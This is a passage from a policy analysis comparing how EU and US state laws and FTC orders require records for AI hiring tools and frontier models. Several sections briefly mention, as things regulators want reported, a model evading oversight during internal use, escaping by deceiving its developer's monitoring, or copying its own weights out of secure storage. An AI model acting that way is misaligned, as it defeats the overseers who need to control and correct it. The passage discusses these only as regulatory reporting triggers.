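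Colorado has also removed the legal advantages of following NIST or ISO. Under the 2024 act, a company that found and corrected its own violation had a defence if it otherwise complied with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. The act also presumed that a company had taken reasonable care, but only if it complied with the act's own duties, so following NIST or ISO wasn't enough by itself. The 2026 act contains neither the defence nor the presumption. An ISO certificate therefore has no special legal effect under the new act, though a company that has one may still be better organised.

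Most of the remaining documentation is for the employer. The developer must describe the tool's uses, data categories and limitations, and provide instructions for monitoring it and for human review. It must also supply the information the employer needs for its letters to rejected applicants, and notify employers of material updates. Public release notes are enough for these updates if the developer alerts each employer to them. Both the developer and the employer must keep proof of compliance, such as version numbers and change logs, for three years. The act doesn't require either of them to file anything routinely with the state.

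Applicants get more, starting with notice before the employer uses the tool, although a prominent public posting will do. If the tool influences a rejection, the employer has 30 days to send a letter describing the decision and the tool's part in it in plain language. The letter must also explain how to request more information, correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The employer has to offer that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

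### What the draft rules would add

The attorney general has to adopt detailed rules before the act takes effect. The Colorado Department of Law published the first draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), in August. The draft would require developers to describe their training data in enough detail to give employers a "meaningful understanding" of it, including whether the data are sensitive or biometric. A developer that withholds information as a trade secret would have to cite the legal authority for doing so and still find a way to satisfy the act without revealing the secret.

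The draft also covers tools with more than one developer. A company that sells employers a hiring product built around another company's decision tool would have to obtain that developer's documents and pass them on to the employers. Under the EU Act, the company and its supplier agree in writing on what information the supplier will provide, so an employer might never see that information.

The letter to the applicant gains the most depth, since the draft would require the employer to give the main reasons for a rejection. "Internal standards" would be too vague, but credit score and length of employment would be specific enough. An employer that relied on a score would have to disclose it, and one that relied on an inference about the applicant would have to explain the inference and identify the data behind it. The applicant could then dispute a wrong employment date or a strange inference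 from a postcode.

But a letter about one person can't reveal a pattern. If the tool marked down thousands of parents for career gaps, each letter might be accurate, and no applicant would see the others. Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots* reports that the department asked for comments on what developers should disclose about testing. However, the August draft's rules for developers don't require any tests.

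Enforcement in Colorado may be light at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, but until 2030 a company will usually have 60 days to fix a violation that the attorney general considers curable. For the 2026–27 budget year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the act, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. Someone working two days a week couldn't read many technical files, which may partly explain why Colorado has documents sent to employers and applicants.

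In April 2026, x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's 2024 act. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is currently suspended. But the attorney general's rulemaking page, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, still gives 1 January 2027 as the starting date and mentions no suspension. A company would therefore be unwise to plan on a delay.

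### California's risk assessments

California regulates automated decisions through privacy law. Its rules start on the same day as Colorado's act, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says they have "vastly different thresholds". Colorado's act covers a ranking that is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, while the regulations California's privacy agency finalised in 2025 cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

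If recruiters read every CV alongside the tool's score, understand the score and have the authority to disregard it, the employer would probably have to give applicants notices in Colorado but not in California. If recruiters read only the fifty highest-ranked CVs, the tool has in effect rejected everyone else by itself, and California's rules probably apply to those rejections.

California and Colorado describe proper human review in similar words, as review by someone who understands the output, considers other evidence and can change the decision. California's rules don't apply to an employer that carries out such a review before the decision, while in Colorado a rejected applicant may request one afterwards. The two states also cover different organisations and data. California's privacy law applies only to businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or data use, and Colorado's act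 covers some data that California exempts (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026).

An employer covered by California's rules must write a risk assessment before it starts using the tool. The assessment covers the purpose, the personal information involved, the tool's logic, the benefits, the possible harm to applicants and the safeguards, and it lists the people who approved it. The employer must review it at least every three years, and sooner if the processing changes materially. The developer must give the employer any facts it has that the employer needs for the assessment. A developer that trains the tool on personal information must also write its own risk assessment.

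The agency routinely receives much less than this. Starting in April 2028, a business must report each year how many assessments it has carried out, the types of processing and the categories of personal information involved, and an executive must attest to the report. The agency or the attorney general can demand the full assessments, which the business must supply within 30 days. An inspector with only the annual report would know that an assessment existed, but not whether it was any good.

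California's regulations contain the broadest recognition clause of the four regimes. A business can use an assessment it wrote for another law, but it must add anything California requires that the assessment lacks, so it can't substitute a shallower file as companies could in the invented example. Since the clause isn't limited to American laws, an employer could in principle start from its European data protection assessment.

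Before using the tool, the employer must give applicants a notice that explains the tool's purpose and how it works. On request, applicants can learn how the tool processed their information and how the employer used the result. They can generally opt out of automated decisions, but an employer need not offer an opt-out in hiring if it uses the tool solely to assess people's ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. This exception gives employers a good reason to test for bias, but it does not specify a test.

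### Records on demand in Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 requires almost no standing records from private companies. It forbids them to develop or use AI with certain intentions, including the intention to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. A difference in outcomes between groups doesn't by itself prove that intention.

If someone complains through the Texas attorney general's website, the attorney general can demand information from the company about the system's purpose and intended use, the type of training data, the inputs, the outputs, any performance metrics the company uses, known limitations, and monitoring and safeguards after release. Nearly all of these subjects are also in Annex IV. But Texas requires only a "high-level description" of several of them, and the company can write it after the complaint arrives, so it can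 describe from memory a decision that a European developer would have had to document beforehand. The attorney general may also demand other documents that the investigation reasonably needs, so a serious case could examine the system in more detail if those documents exist.

Unlike Colorado, Texas rewards companies for following NIST's guidance. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk framework. It also has a defence if it finds the violation through its own testing or feedback from others. This defence is a little odd for discrimination, because the violation requires intent and a bias test only reveals differences in outcomes. It might help a head office that discovers a rogue team has discriminated intentionally, but it gives most employers little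 reason to run such a test.

### The hiring tool under all four regimes

The table covers a private employer that is large enough for California's rules to apply and lets the tool reject applicants without human review. Each cell shows who writes the record, who sees it and how deep it is. The depth figures are judgements about the legal wording, and a lawyer could reasonably score some of them one point higher or lower.

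| Item | EU | Colorado | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use and known limits | Developer → authority, employer, public: 2 | Developer → employer: 1 | Developer → employer → agency on request: 1 | Company → attorney general after a complaint: 1 |
| Training data | Developer → authority on request: 2–3 | Developer → employer: 1 | Developer → agency on request: 1 | Company → attorney general after a complaint: 1 |
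| Bias test | Developer → authority on request: 2–3 | 0 | 0 | 0, though the attorney general can demand existing metrics |
| Logs of use | Developer and employer → authority on request: 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes to the tool | Developer → authority on request: 2 | Developer → employer: 1 | Employer → agency on request: 1 | 0 |
| Quality management | Developer → authority on request: 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, though following NIST can support a defence |
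| Impact or risk assessment | 0 (public employer → authority: 1) | 0 | Employer → agency, in full only on request: 1 | 0 |
| Notice before use | Employer → applicants: 1 | Employer → applicants: 1 | Employer → applicants: 1 | 0 |
| Explanation of a rejection | Employer → applicant who asks: 1 | Employer → every rejected applicant: 1 (2 under the draft rules) | Employer → applicant who asks: 2 | 0 |
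| Serious incidents | Developer → authority: 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The EU requires much more evidence about the tool as a whole, which would help a regulator looking for a pattern of bias. But a rejected applicant may get a fuller account of the decision in California, or in Colorado if the draft rules survive. Someone whose CV the tool misread would probably find Colorado's letter more useful than the EU's evidence.

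Despite the zeros, anti-discrimination law applies to employers in all three states. A court can order a company to hand over whatever evidence it has, but a company that never ran a bias test will have no result to produce.

### The argument over Colorado's rules

Business groups have used Colorado's rulemaking to press for alignment. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that a revised October draft differs unnecessarily from similar federal and state frameworks and should be compatible with the compliance systems companies already have.

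The October draft would require an employer's letter to a rejected applicant to name each source of personal data, including particular data brokers, courts and former employers. The Chamber has asked for categories such as "public records" instead, as in Colorado's general privacy law. It argues that the act doesn't require names, and that an employer with many suppliers may be unable to trace every source. Tracing data through a chain of brokers could well be expensive. But an applicant whom the tool has confused with a convicted criminal needs to know which court record to correct, and "public records" won't help much. Alignment here would mean adopting the less detailed of two existing rules.

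Other requests in the letter have little to do with alignment. The Chamber opposes giving applicants their final score, because competitors or fraudsters might use scores to work out how a model operates. That danger seems more plausible for fraud detection than for one applicant's ranking. The Chamber also wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. It has a stronger case here, since the rules may appear only weeks before they apply. The department has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but that doesn't bind later enforcement.

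The most interesting dispute is about when the act applies. Under the October draft, the state would presume that a tool influenced a decision if the recruiter reviewed its output and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful recruiter will often agree with an accurate tool. That is true, but without the presumption the attorney general might have to prove what the recruiter was thinking. The employer could rebut the presumption with evidence, such as notes made at the time that show an independent review. The rule would therefore encourage employers to record how people reach their decisions, which none of the records Colorado lists covers very well.

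Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that at the hearing on 26 October, groups from technology, banking and other industries complained of conflicts with existing laws and too little time to comply. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, made a milder request in *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking*. It asked the state to align the act's definitions with those in Colorado's privacy law and to clarify the transparency duties so that companies can comply with both laws. The state could adopt common definitions without reducing what companies must record.

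In July, EPIC (2026), a privacy research centre, and two other consumer groups, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, urged the department to close loopholes in the act's text. They called for stronger rules again in October. Their approach could make Colorado's rules less like other states', at least until those states copied them. But matching the act to other laws won't help applicants if all of these laws require too little.

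### Subject, format and content

The four jurisdictions agree most on what must be documented. All of them can require a description of the tool's purpose, limits and training data. The EU, Colorado and California also overlap on changes to the tool, notices to applicants and explanations of rejections, so those three share five of the ten items in the table. Only the EU requires a bias test, logs of use, quality management documents and incident reports. These include the records most likely to reveal a fault the developer didn't already know about.

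**Format.** The four jurisdictions have almost no format in common. The EU is preparing forms for smaller developers and for fundamental rights assessments, and California prescribes what goes into the annual report to its agency. Colorado's August draft requires at least 12-point type in posted letters to rejected applicants but sets no layout for the developer's technical documents. Texas has no standard form for a company's answers. A developer could still reuse much of its text by organising everything under Annex IV's headings and extracting what each state requires, because the states mostly don't prescribe a layout.

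The four regimes agree on little of what a record must contain. A common-core record for all four would contain two items at depth 1, and in Texas the developer would need those only after a complaint. A combined record would consist largely of the European file, plus California's risk assessment and the fuller American explanations to applicants. The EU's requirements for hiring may also come to differ between member states, because the Act lets them adopt rules on employers' use of AI that protect workers better.

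The recent changes don't suggest that the American laws are moving towards Europe's. Colorado's 2024 act, with its impact assessments and reports of discrimination risks, resembled the EU Act more closely than its replacement does. The new act, with its notices, corrections and explanations for individuals, is closer to California's rules. Bradford's Brussels effect would have to reach these records through companies that choose to reuse their European files, because Colorado's legislature has moved away from the EU's approach.

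## Comparing the laws on frontier model developers: the EU, California, New York and Illinois

Laws on the most capable AI models have converged much further than laws on hiring software. California, New York and Illinois have passed nearly the same statute, and the EU expects documents with similar names. California's law and the EU's duties on general-purpose models already apply. The Commission could not enforce the EU duties until 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

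### The EU's three records

Every developer of a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses what the AI Act calls "systemic risk", the developer must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attack. The basic duties start at 10²³ computing operations in training and the full set at 10²⁵, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier laws by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, can also apply the full set to a model below the higher threshold.

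The Act describes these duties in general terms. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), provides more detail. A company may sign the Code or show in some other way that it complies with the Act, and signing isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories write three main records.

| Record | What it covers | Who receives it | When |
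|---|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form | Technical facts about one model | AI Office, on request; companies building on the model get the parts meant for them | Complete when the model goes on the market |
| Safety and security framework | How the company manages systemic risks from all its models | AI Office, without redactions | Within five business days of the company approving it |
| Model report | One model's risks, tests and safeguards, and why the company considers the risks acceptable | AI Office, with redactions only where national security law requires them | By the time the model goes on the market |

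The first record is the least demanding. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), a website that reproduces the Code's text, includes the rules on who can see the completed form. The AI Office must give a legal basis and a purpose for each request, and may ask only for the items it strictly needs. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. A company building on the model can ask for further information and should usually get it within 14 days. Developers of free, open-source models don't need the form unless the model poses systemic risk.

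In the framework, a company defines tiers of risk and describes the safeguards each tier would require. It must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached, and explain the assumptions behind the estimate. At least once a year after the first release, it must assess whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it, and identify any occasions when they did not.

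Much of the checkable evidence is in the model report. There the developer has to justify its decision to release the model, including the safety margins, and state the conditions under which the justification would fail. It must also provide all the test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, the methods used, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more.

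The samples could help explain a low reported score on, for example, a test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons. If the transcripts show the model refusing to answer, the score is weak evidence of what the model knows, and someone who removed its safeguards might get a much higher one. An official who had only the score couldn't tell whether the model had refused. The report is therefore at depth 2 for the AI Office, and at depth 3 where the developer hands over the test data and code, which the Code lists as one way to show that results are reproducible.

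A company normally updates the report every six months for its most capable models. It can deliver the first version up to 15 business days late if it has given the AI Office an interim report with its justification for release and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith.

The public will see much less, because signatories publish summaries of the framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information.

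### One statute in three states

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

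Large developers must publish a framework describing how they approach ten topics. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, their safeguards, use of outside assessors, protection of unreleased model weights, and response to incidents. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.) Developers must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

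Before or at release, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with seven basic facts:

- the developer's website;
- a way for people to contact it;
- the release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the kinds of output it produces;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions on use.

None of these facts would help anyone judge whether the model is dangerous. Large developers also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework. The law doesn't prescribe tests or require the underlying data, so these summaries could be anywhere between depth 1 and depth 2.

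New York amended its RAISE Act to use the same text as California's law. The legislature had first passed a stricter version, and the governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains California's definition of catastrophic risk, its four kinds of reportable incident, its ten framework topics and its seven basic facts. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports identical.

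The California and New York requirements are nearly identical. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A court might treat the difference as insignificant, but New York's attorney general could use it against a company that wrote one vague sentence per topic.

Illinois followed with a law signed on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) again repeats the definitions and lists almost word for word. The states differ mainly in deadlines and enforcement.

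| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Statement of who owns the company | No | Every two years | Every year |
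| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The main penalty clauses in all three statutes apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to publish the seven facts and report incidents, but these clauses set no penalty for failing to do so.

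All three states let developers include the transparency report in a longer document, such as the system card they already publish with a new model, so a company can write one system card for all three. Illinois also requires large developers to make their summaries machine-readable, so that claims about models are easier to verify. Software could then compare different companies' summaries, but only if the companies describe their tests in comparable terms.

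The laws may become less similar over time. New York's office can require further reports, such as information after an incident, without new legislation. California's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

### What an Illinois auditor will check

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with its rules on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks and false statements. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has a comparable requirement. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier safety and no financial interest in the developer. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but can't make payment depend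 on the findings.

The audit covers whether the company followed its own framework. Suppose the framework requires a biological-weapons test before every release, and extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60%. The auditor can check that the company ran the test, read the score and see whether the safeguards were in place. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to ask whether 60% is a sensible threshold or whether the test measures anything useful, so a company with a weak framework could still get an excellent audit.

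According to CSIS, the EU Code instead requires developers to have independent evaluators test the model itself, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find suitable experts. Those evaluators might discover a danger that the framework missed, but they wouldn't necessarily notice that the company had broken its promises. A company subject to both regimes would need both kinds of review and couldn't substitute one report for the other.

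Illinois gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe the method, any material deviations and the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the state. The auditor may therefore see evidence at depth 3, while Illinois officials normally see only the redacted report. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, receives the full framework and model report.

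### Nine frameworks with the same four measures

CSIS has published the broadest comparison of these laws, which goes up to June 2026. It compares nine texts measure by measure: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU Code, the commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and a model law that Anthropic proposed. Four measures recur throughout: writing a safety framework, publishing at least part of it, assessing the risks of models, and taking steps to reduce those risks.

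CSIS found four differences in scope, including who has duties and which training compute thresholds apply. Most of the texts cover only developers, but SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, also covered companies that rent out computing power. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have full safety duties in the EU and none in the three states. CSIS cites estimates from May 2026 that put three models above the American threshold and about fifteen more between the EU and American thresholds, so roughly six times as many models exceeded the EU threshold. Both numbers have probably risen since.

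The other two differences are in which risks the laws cover and how severe the harm must be. The American bills cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight and, in most of the bills, loss of control. The EU also covers risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. Under the enacted state laws, a catastrophe must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a model disrupted a regional power grid and caused $200 million of damage without hurting anyone, the developer would have two days to report it under the EU Code, but the damage would be too small to count as a catastrophe under the state laws.

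The comparison covers nine texts, but it is weaker evidence of worldwide agreement than it appears. Six of the texts come from American states whose legislators borrowed from one another, and only three of those six became law. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and the bills in Michigan and Massachusetts had not passed. CSIS itself attributes the similarity to "coevolution", in which the same few companies lobbied everywhere and some of the same experts advised on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, supported SB 1047 in California and then chaired a working group for the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write both the Code's transparency chapter and a report on frontier policy for California's governor. CSIS therefore doubts that the EU exported its rules through a Brussels effect. The threshold in most of the state bills comes from President Biden's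 2023 order.

The history of the bills also supports the fear that agreement produces only a thin common core. California's legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's bill lost a similar requirement, its protection for whistleblowers and a ban on releasing models that pose too high a risk. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with later bills moving quickly towards it, and calls the most widely accepted measures the "minimum common denominator". The Illinois legislature, however, went further by adding an audit to the common text.

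### One theft under four laws

Incident reporting rules can differ greatly even when they cover the same subject. All four regimes have rules on stolen model weights. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of its best model, but nobody has been hurt. On 22 March the developer learns that the thief used the model in an attack on a hospital and that a patient died as a result.

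| Date | EU Code | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March: theft discovered | Report due by 6 March | No report due | No report due |
| 22 March: death discovered | Report on the death due by 1 April | Report due by 6 April | Report due by 25 March |
| Afterwards | Updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Amended report optional | Amended report optional |

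The Code lists the exfiltration of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, whether an intruder takes them or the model copies itself out of secure storage. Developers must report a breach within five days, even if they only reasonably suspect one. Because the Code lists exfiltration explicitly, a signatory would find it hard to argue that it doesn't have to report it on the grounds that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention stolen weights and prevails over the Code's.

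Under the three states' laws, unauthorised access to the weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The developer therefore has nothing to report for the first three weeks, when a warning would be most useful to hospitals. Even after the death, the company might argue that the thief caused it rather than the theft. The duty to warn an authority within 24 hours of an imminent risk of death doesn't help, because it covers only what is already a critical safety incident.

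However, if a model escapes by deceiving the company's monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, all three states require a report even if nobody was injured.

Legislators may have chosen the narrow wording because "unauthorized access" could include trivial cases, such as an engineer opening the wrong folder, that a state office doesn't need to hear about. But they could have excluded those cases without requiring an injury. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has a broader definition, which also covers a theft that causes loss of property.

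This is an example of the shared blind spot that theory predicts. Offices in three states will receive incident reports, but none would receive one about the theft because all three states copied the same definition. If New York had written its own definition, the company might have had to tell at least one American regulator. The EU's AI Office would receive a report by 6 March but would have to keep it confidential.

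CSIS also lists a typical deadline of 15 days for Illinois, but the enacted text gives 72 hours. The error matters for its conclusion that developers have more time in the EU than under most American bills. Developers have five days to report a cybersecurity breach in the EU, compared with three in New York and 15 in California.

The reports differ in depth too. The states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, which is depth 1. The EU's first report also describes the chain of events and the company's response, and the final one includes a root cause analysis with the model's relevant inputs and outputs. An engineer at another company could learn from the EU's final report how to prevent the same failure, but nobody is allowed to show it to them. The states will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California,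 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

### Models that stay inside the company

The American laws are stronger in one respect on models that a company uses only internally. A developer can run its most capable model for months before release, for instance to write code or help train the next model. If that model evaded oversight, outsiders might never find out.

All three states require large developers to cover internal use in their frameworks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California, a company can set a different reasonable schedule by informing the state in writing, but in New York the state's office must agree to the change. The duty covers "any assessment", so a company that hasn't assessed this risk may have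 nothing to send. It would then be in breach only if its framework had promised an assessment.

Samwald and colleagues define "use" to include use by the developer, and signatories must keep assessing risks throughout development. The model report must explain how the developer has used the model, including to develop or oversee other models. But the developer has to provide that report only when it puts the model on the market. If it never puts its best model on the market, the AI Office will have the framework and perhaps some information about that model in the reports on other models, but no report on the model itself. A combined record would need the American quarterly summary as well as the European file.

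In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations because of the model's ability to find security flaws. A release like that would normally require a transparency report under the state laws, even though the public can't use the model. The state definitions of deployment include giving a model to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model (Illinois also exempts research).

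### Whose records the states accept

Each state law has a recognition clause that covers only federal rules. California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it is intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk and its rules on incident reporting are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal rules then counts as complying with the state's section on incidents. If it breaks the federal rules, it also breaks California law. This comes close to the equivalence check that prevents recognition from lowering depth.

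New York's clause is almost the same, but the developer must also send the state a copy of each federal report at the time of filing. New York officials would therefore still learn of the incidents, while California's might not.

Illinois lets federal standards replace more of its requirements, but it sets an extra condition. A developer counts as complying with the whole Act to the extent that it meets a designated federal standard, so the standard could also replace the framework and the transparency report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the federal standard must require independent audits at least as rigorous as those in Illinois. Without that condition, a developer could have used a weaker federal rule to avoid the audit.

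None of the three state laws accepts a record made for the EU or another state in place of its own. An earlier Illinois bill, SB 3444, reportedly would have accepted compliance with EU requirements, but the enacted text does not. For now this adds little work for developers, because the same system card satisfies all three states and can reuse text from the company's EU model report. However, the company has to send a separate incident report to each state, which may take staff away from more urgent work three days after an incident.

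### The federal drafts

Congress could make these clauses irrelevant. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to CSIS, the draft's part on frontier models has the same core as the state laws, and the draft would block state laws on AI development for three years. It also adopts a system recently enacted by Virginia and Connecticut, in which private bodies called independent verification organisations check AI developers. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed a similar role for private certifiers.

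If the draft became law, developers would write one framework and answer to one authority, and the Illinois audit might disappear before any auditor had started work. The effect on oversight would depend on what the verification organisations had to examine. They could find more than an Illinois auditor if they tested models, but would find less if they only confirmed that a framework existed.

The White House began opposing state regulation of AI before Congress started drafting an alternative. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. After the release of Mythos, the administration considered requiring government review of powerful models, but its June 2026 order only lets companies give the government early access voluntarily. Such a programme could not serve as the federal standard in any of the three states unless it also included rules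 on incident reporting.

### Is the shared text a baseline or a minimum?

Supporters see the three state statutes as a working national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a "de facto national compliance standard" because developers offer the same models across the country and will operate in all three states. At the signing of the Illinois law, Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president should have passed similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a first step that uses structured transparency to build the evidence for later regulation.

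That argument depends on the evidence the laws will collect. The annual totals of critical safety incidents may well be zero in most years, because the definition leaves out thefts without injuries and most near misses. A legislator who reads "no incidents" won't know whether the models were safe or the definition was too narrow. The published frameworks and summaries may be more useful evidence, since researchers can at least compare what different companies promise.

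Critics object that companies have to disclose what they intend to do, but nobody has to verify that they did it. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles, including safety, accountability and data stewardship, and found only partial or vague alignment. It questions whether regulation centred on disclosure is adequate for catastrophic risk. The low scores show that SB 53 omits parts of the framework chosen for the analysis, but they don't measure how well the law works.

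The criticism also slightly understates what SB 53 requires. A large developer must publish its framework and comply with it, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. Materially false statements about catastrophic risk are illegal unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Employees who work on these risks can report violations without losing their jobs. If a company promised to test a model for biological-weapons risks and didn't, California could sue. But SB 53 gives the state no routine access to test results or logs, so it would probably depend on an employee to report the missing test.

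The duty to comply also gives lawyers a reason to make frameworks vaguer, because a promise to stop training at a precise threshold is much easier to break than a promise to "consider appropriate measures". New York's requirement for detail discourages vagueness, and the Illinois audit may too, since an auditor would struggle to confirm compliance with a sentence that commits the company to nothing. The EU Code addresses the problem more directly by requiring companies to define and justify their risk tiers and to send the AI Office the test results that show which tier a model has reached.

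## Records demanded case by case: FTC orders and UK regulators

The laws on hiring tools and frontier models list in advance what a company must write down. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no such list for AI, and neither do most UK regulators. They enforce older laws on consumer protection, privacy or banking, and decide what to ask for when a company or product comes to their attention. Some of their demands for test evidence go further than the EU's technical file, but these demands bind very few companies.

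### Evidence before the claim

The FTC's power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and doesn't mention AI. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it is likely to cause them substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

The duty to keep evidence comes from advertising law. In a policy statement, the FTC (1984) says that a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If the advertisement says "tests prove", the company must already have the tests. Otherwise the FTC judges what is reasonable by the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and the amount of evidence experts would expect. A company that advertises first and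 tests later has broken the law even if the tests support the claim, though the FTC may then decide not to sue.

The FTC's power to ask for evidence behind advertising claims fills part of a gap in the state laws. Colorado doesn't require the vendor of a hiring tool to test for bias, but if the vendor claims on its website that the tool treats men and women equally, the FTC can ask what evidence it had when it published the claim. A vendor can avoid that question by saying nothing about fairness, so the doctrine encourages modest advertising as well as careful testing.

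Under the policy, approval from an industry self-regulation group also won't automatically protect a company from the FTC, so a private AI certificate probably wouldn't either.

### The Rite Aid order

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. In December 2023 the FTC alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches, and that employees had followed innocent customers, searched them or called the police. False matches were more likely in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had neither tested the system's accuracy before using it nor asked its suppliers whether they had.

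The FTC's case against Rite Aid was partly about missing paperwork. A 2010 FTC order required Rite Aid to make sure that its suppliers protected personal data. According to the complaint, the company carried out many of these checks orally and had no documents to back them up, even for suppliers it considered high-risk. Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) notes that the FTC began investigating Rite Aid's compliance in 2020, the year Reuters published an investigation of its facial recognition cameras.

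The 2023 settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. The company had 45 days to delete the photos and videos and 60 days to identify everyone who had received copies and tell them to do the same, according to the HIPAA Journal. Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus* adds that Rite Aid also had to delete any models and algorithms derived from the images. The EU's documentation rules contain no comparable requirement. Deletion protects the people in the photos, but it also destroys evidence, because nobody can rerun a deleted model to check how often it was wrong.

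If Rite Aid wanted to use another biometric security system, or return to facial recognition after the ban, it first had to write a "system assessment". Zweifel-Keegan, in *Biased AI systems face the music*, lists what the assessment had to cover:

- the harm that wrong matches could do to customers, including stigma and severe distress;
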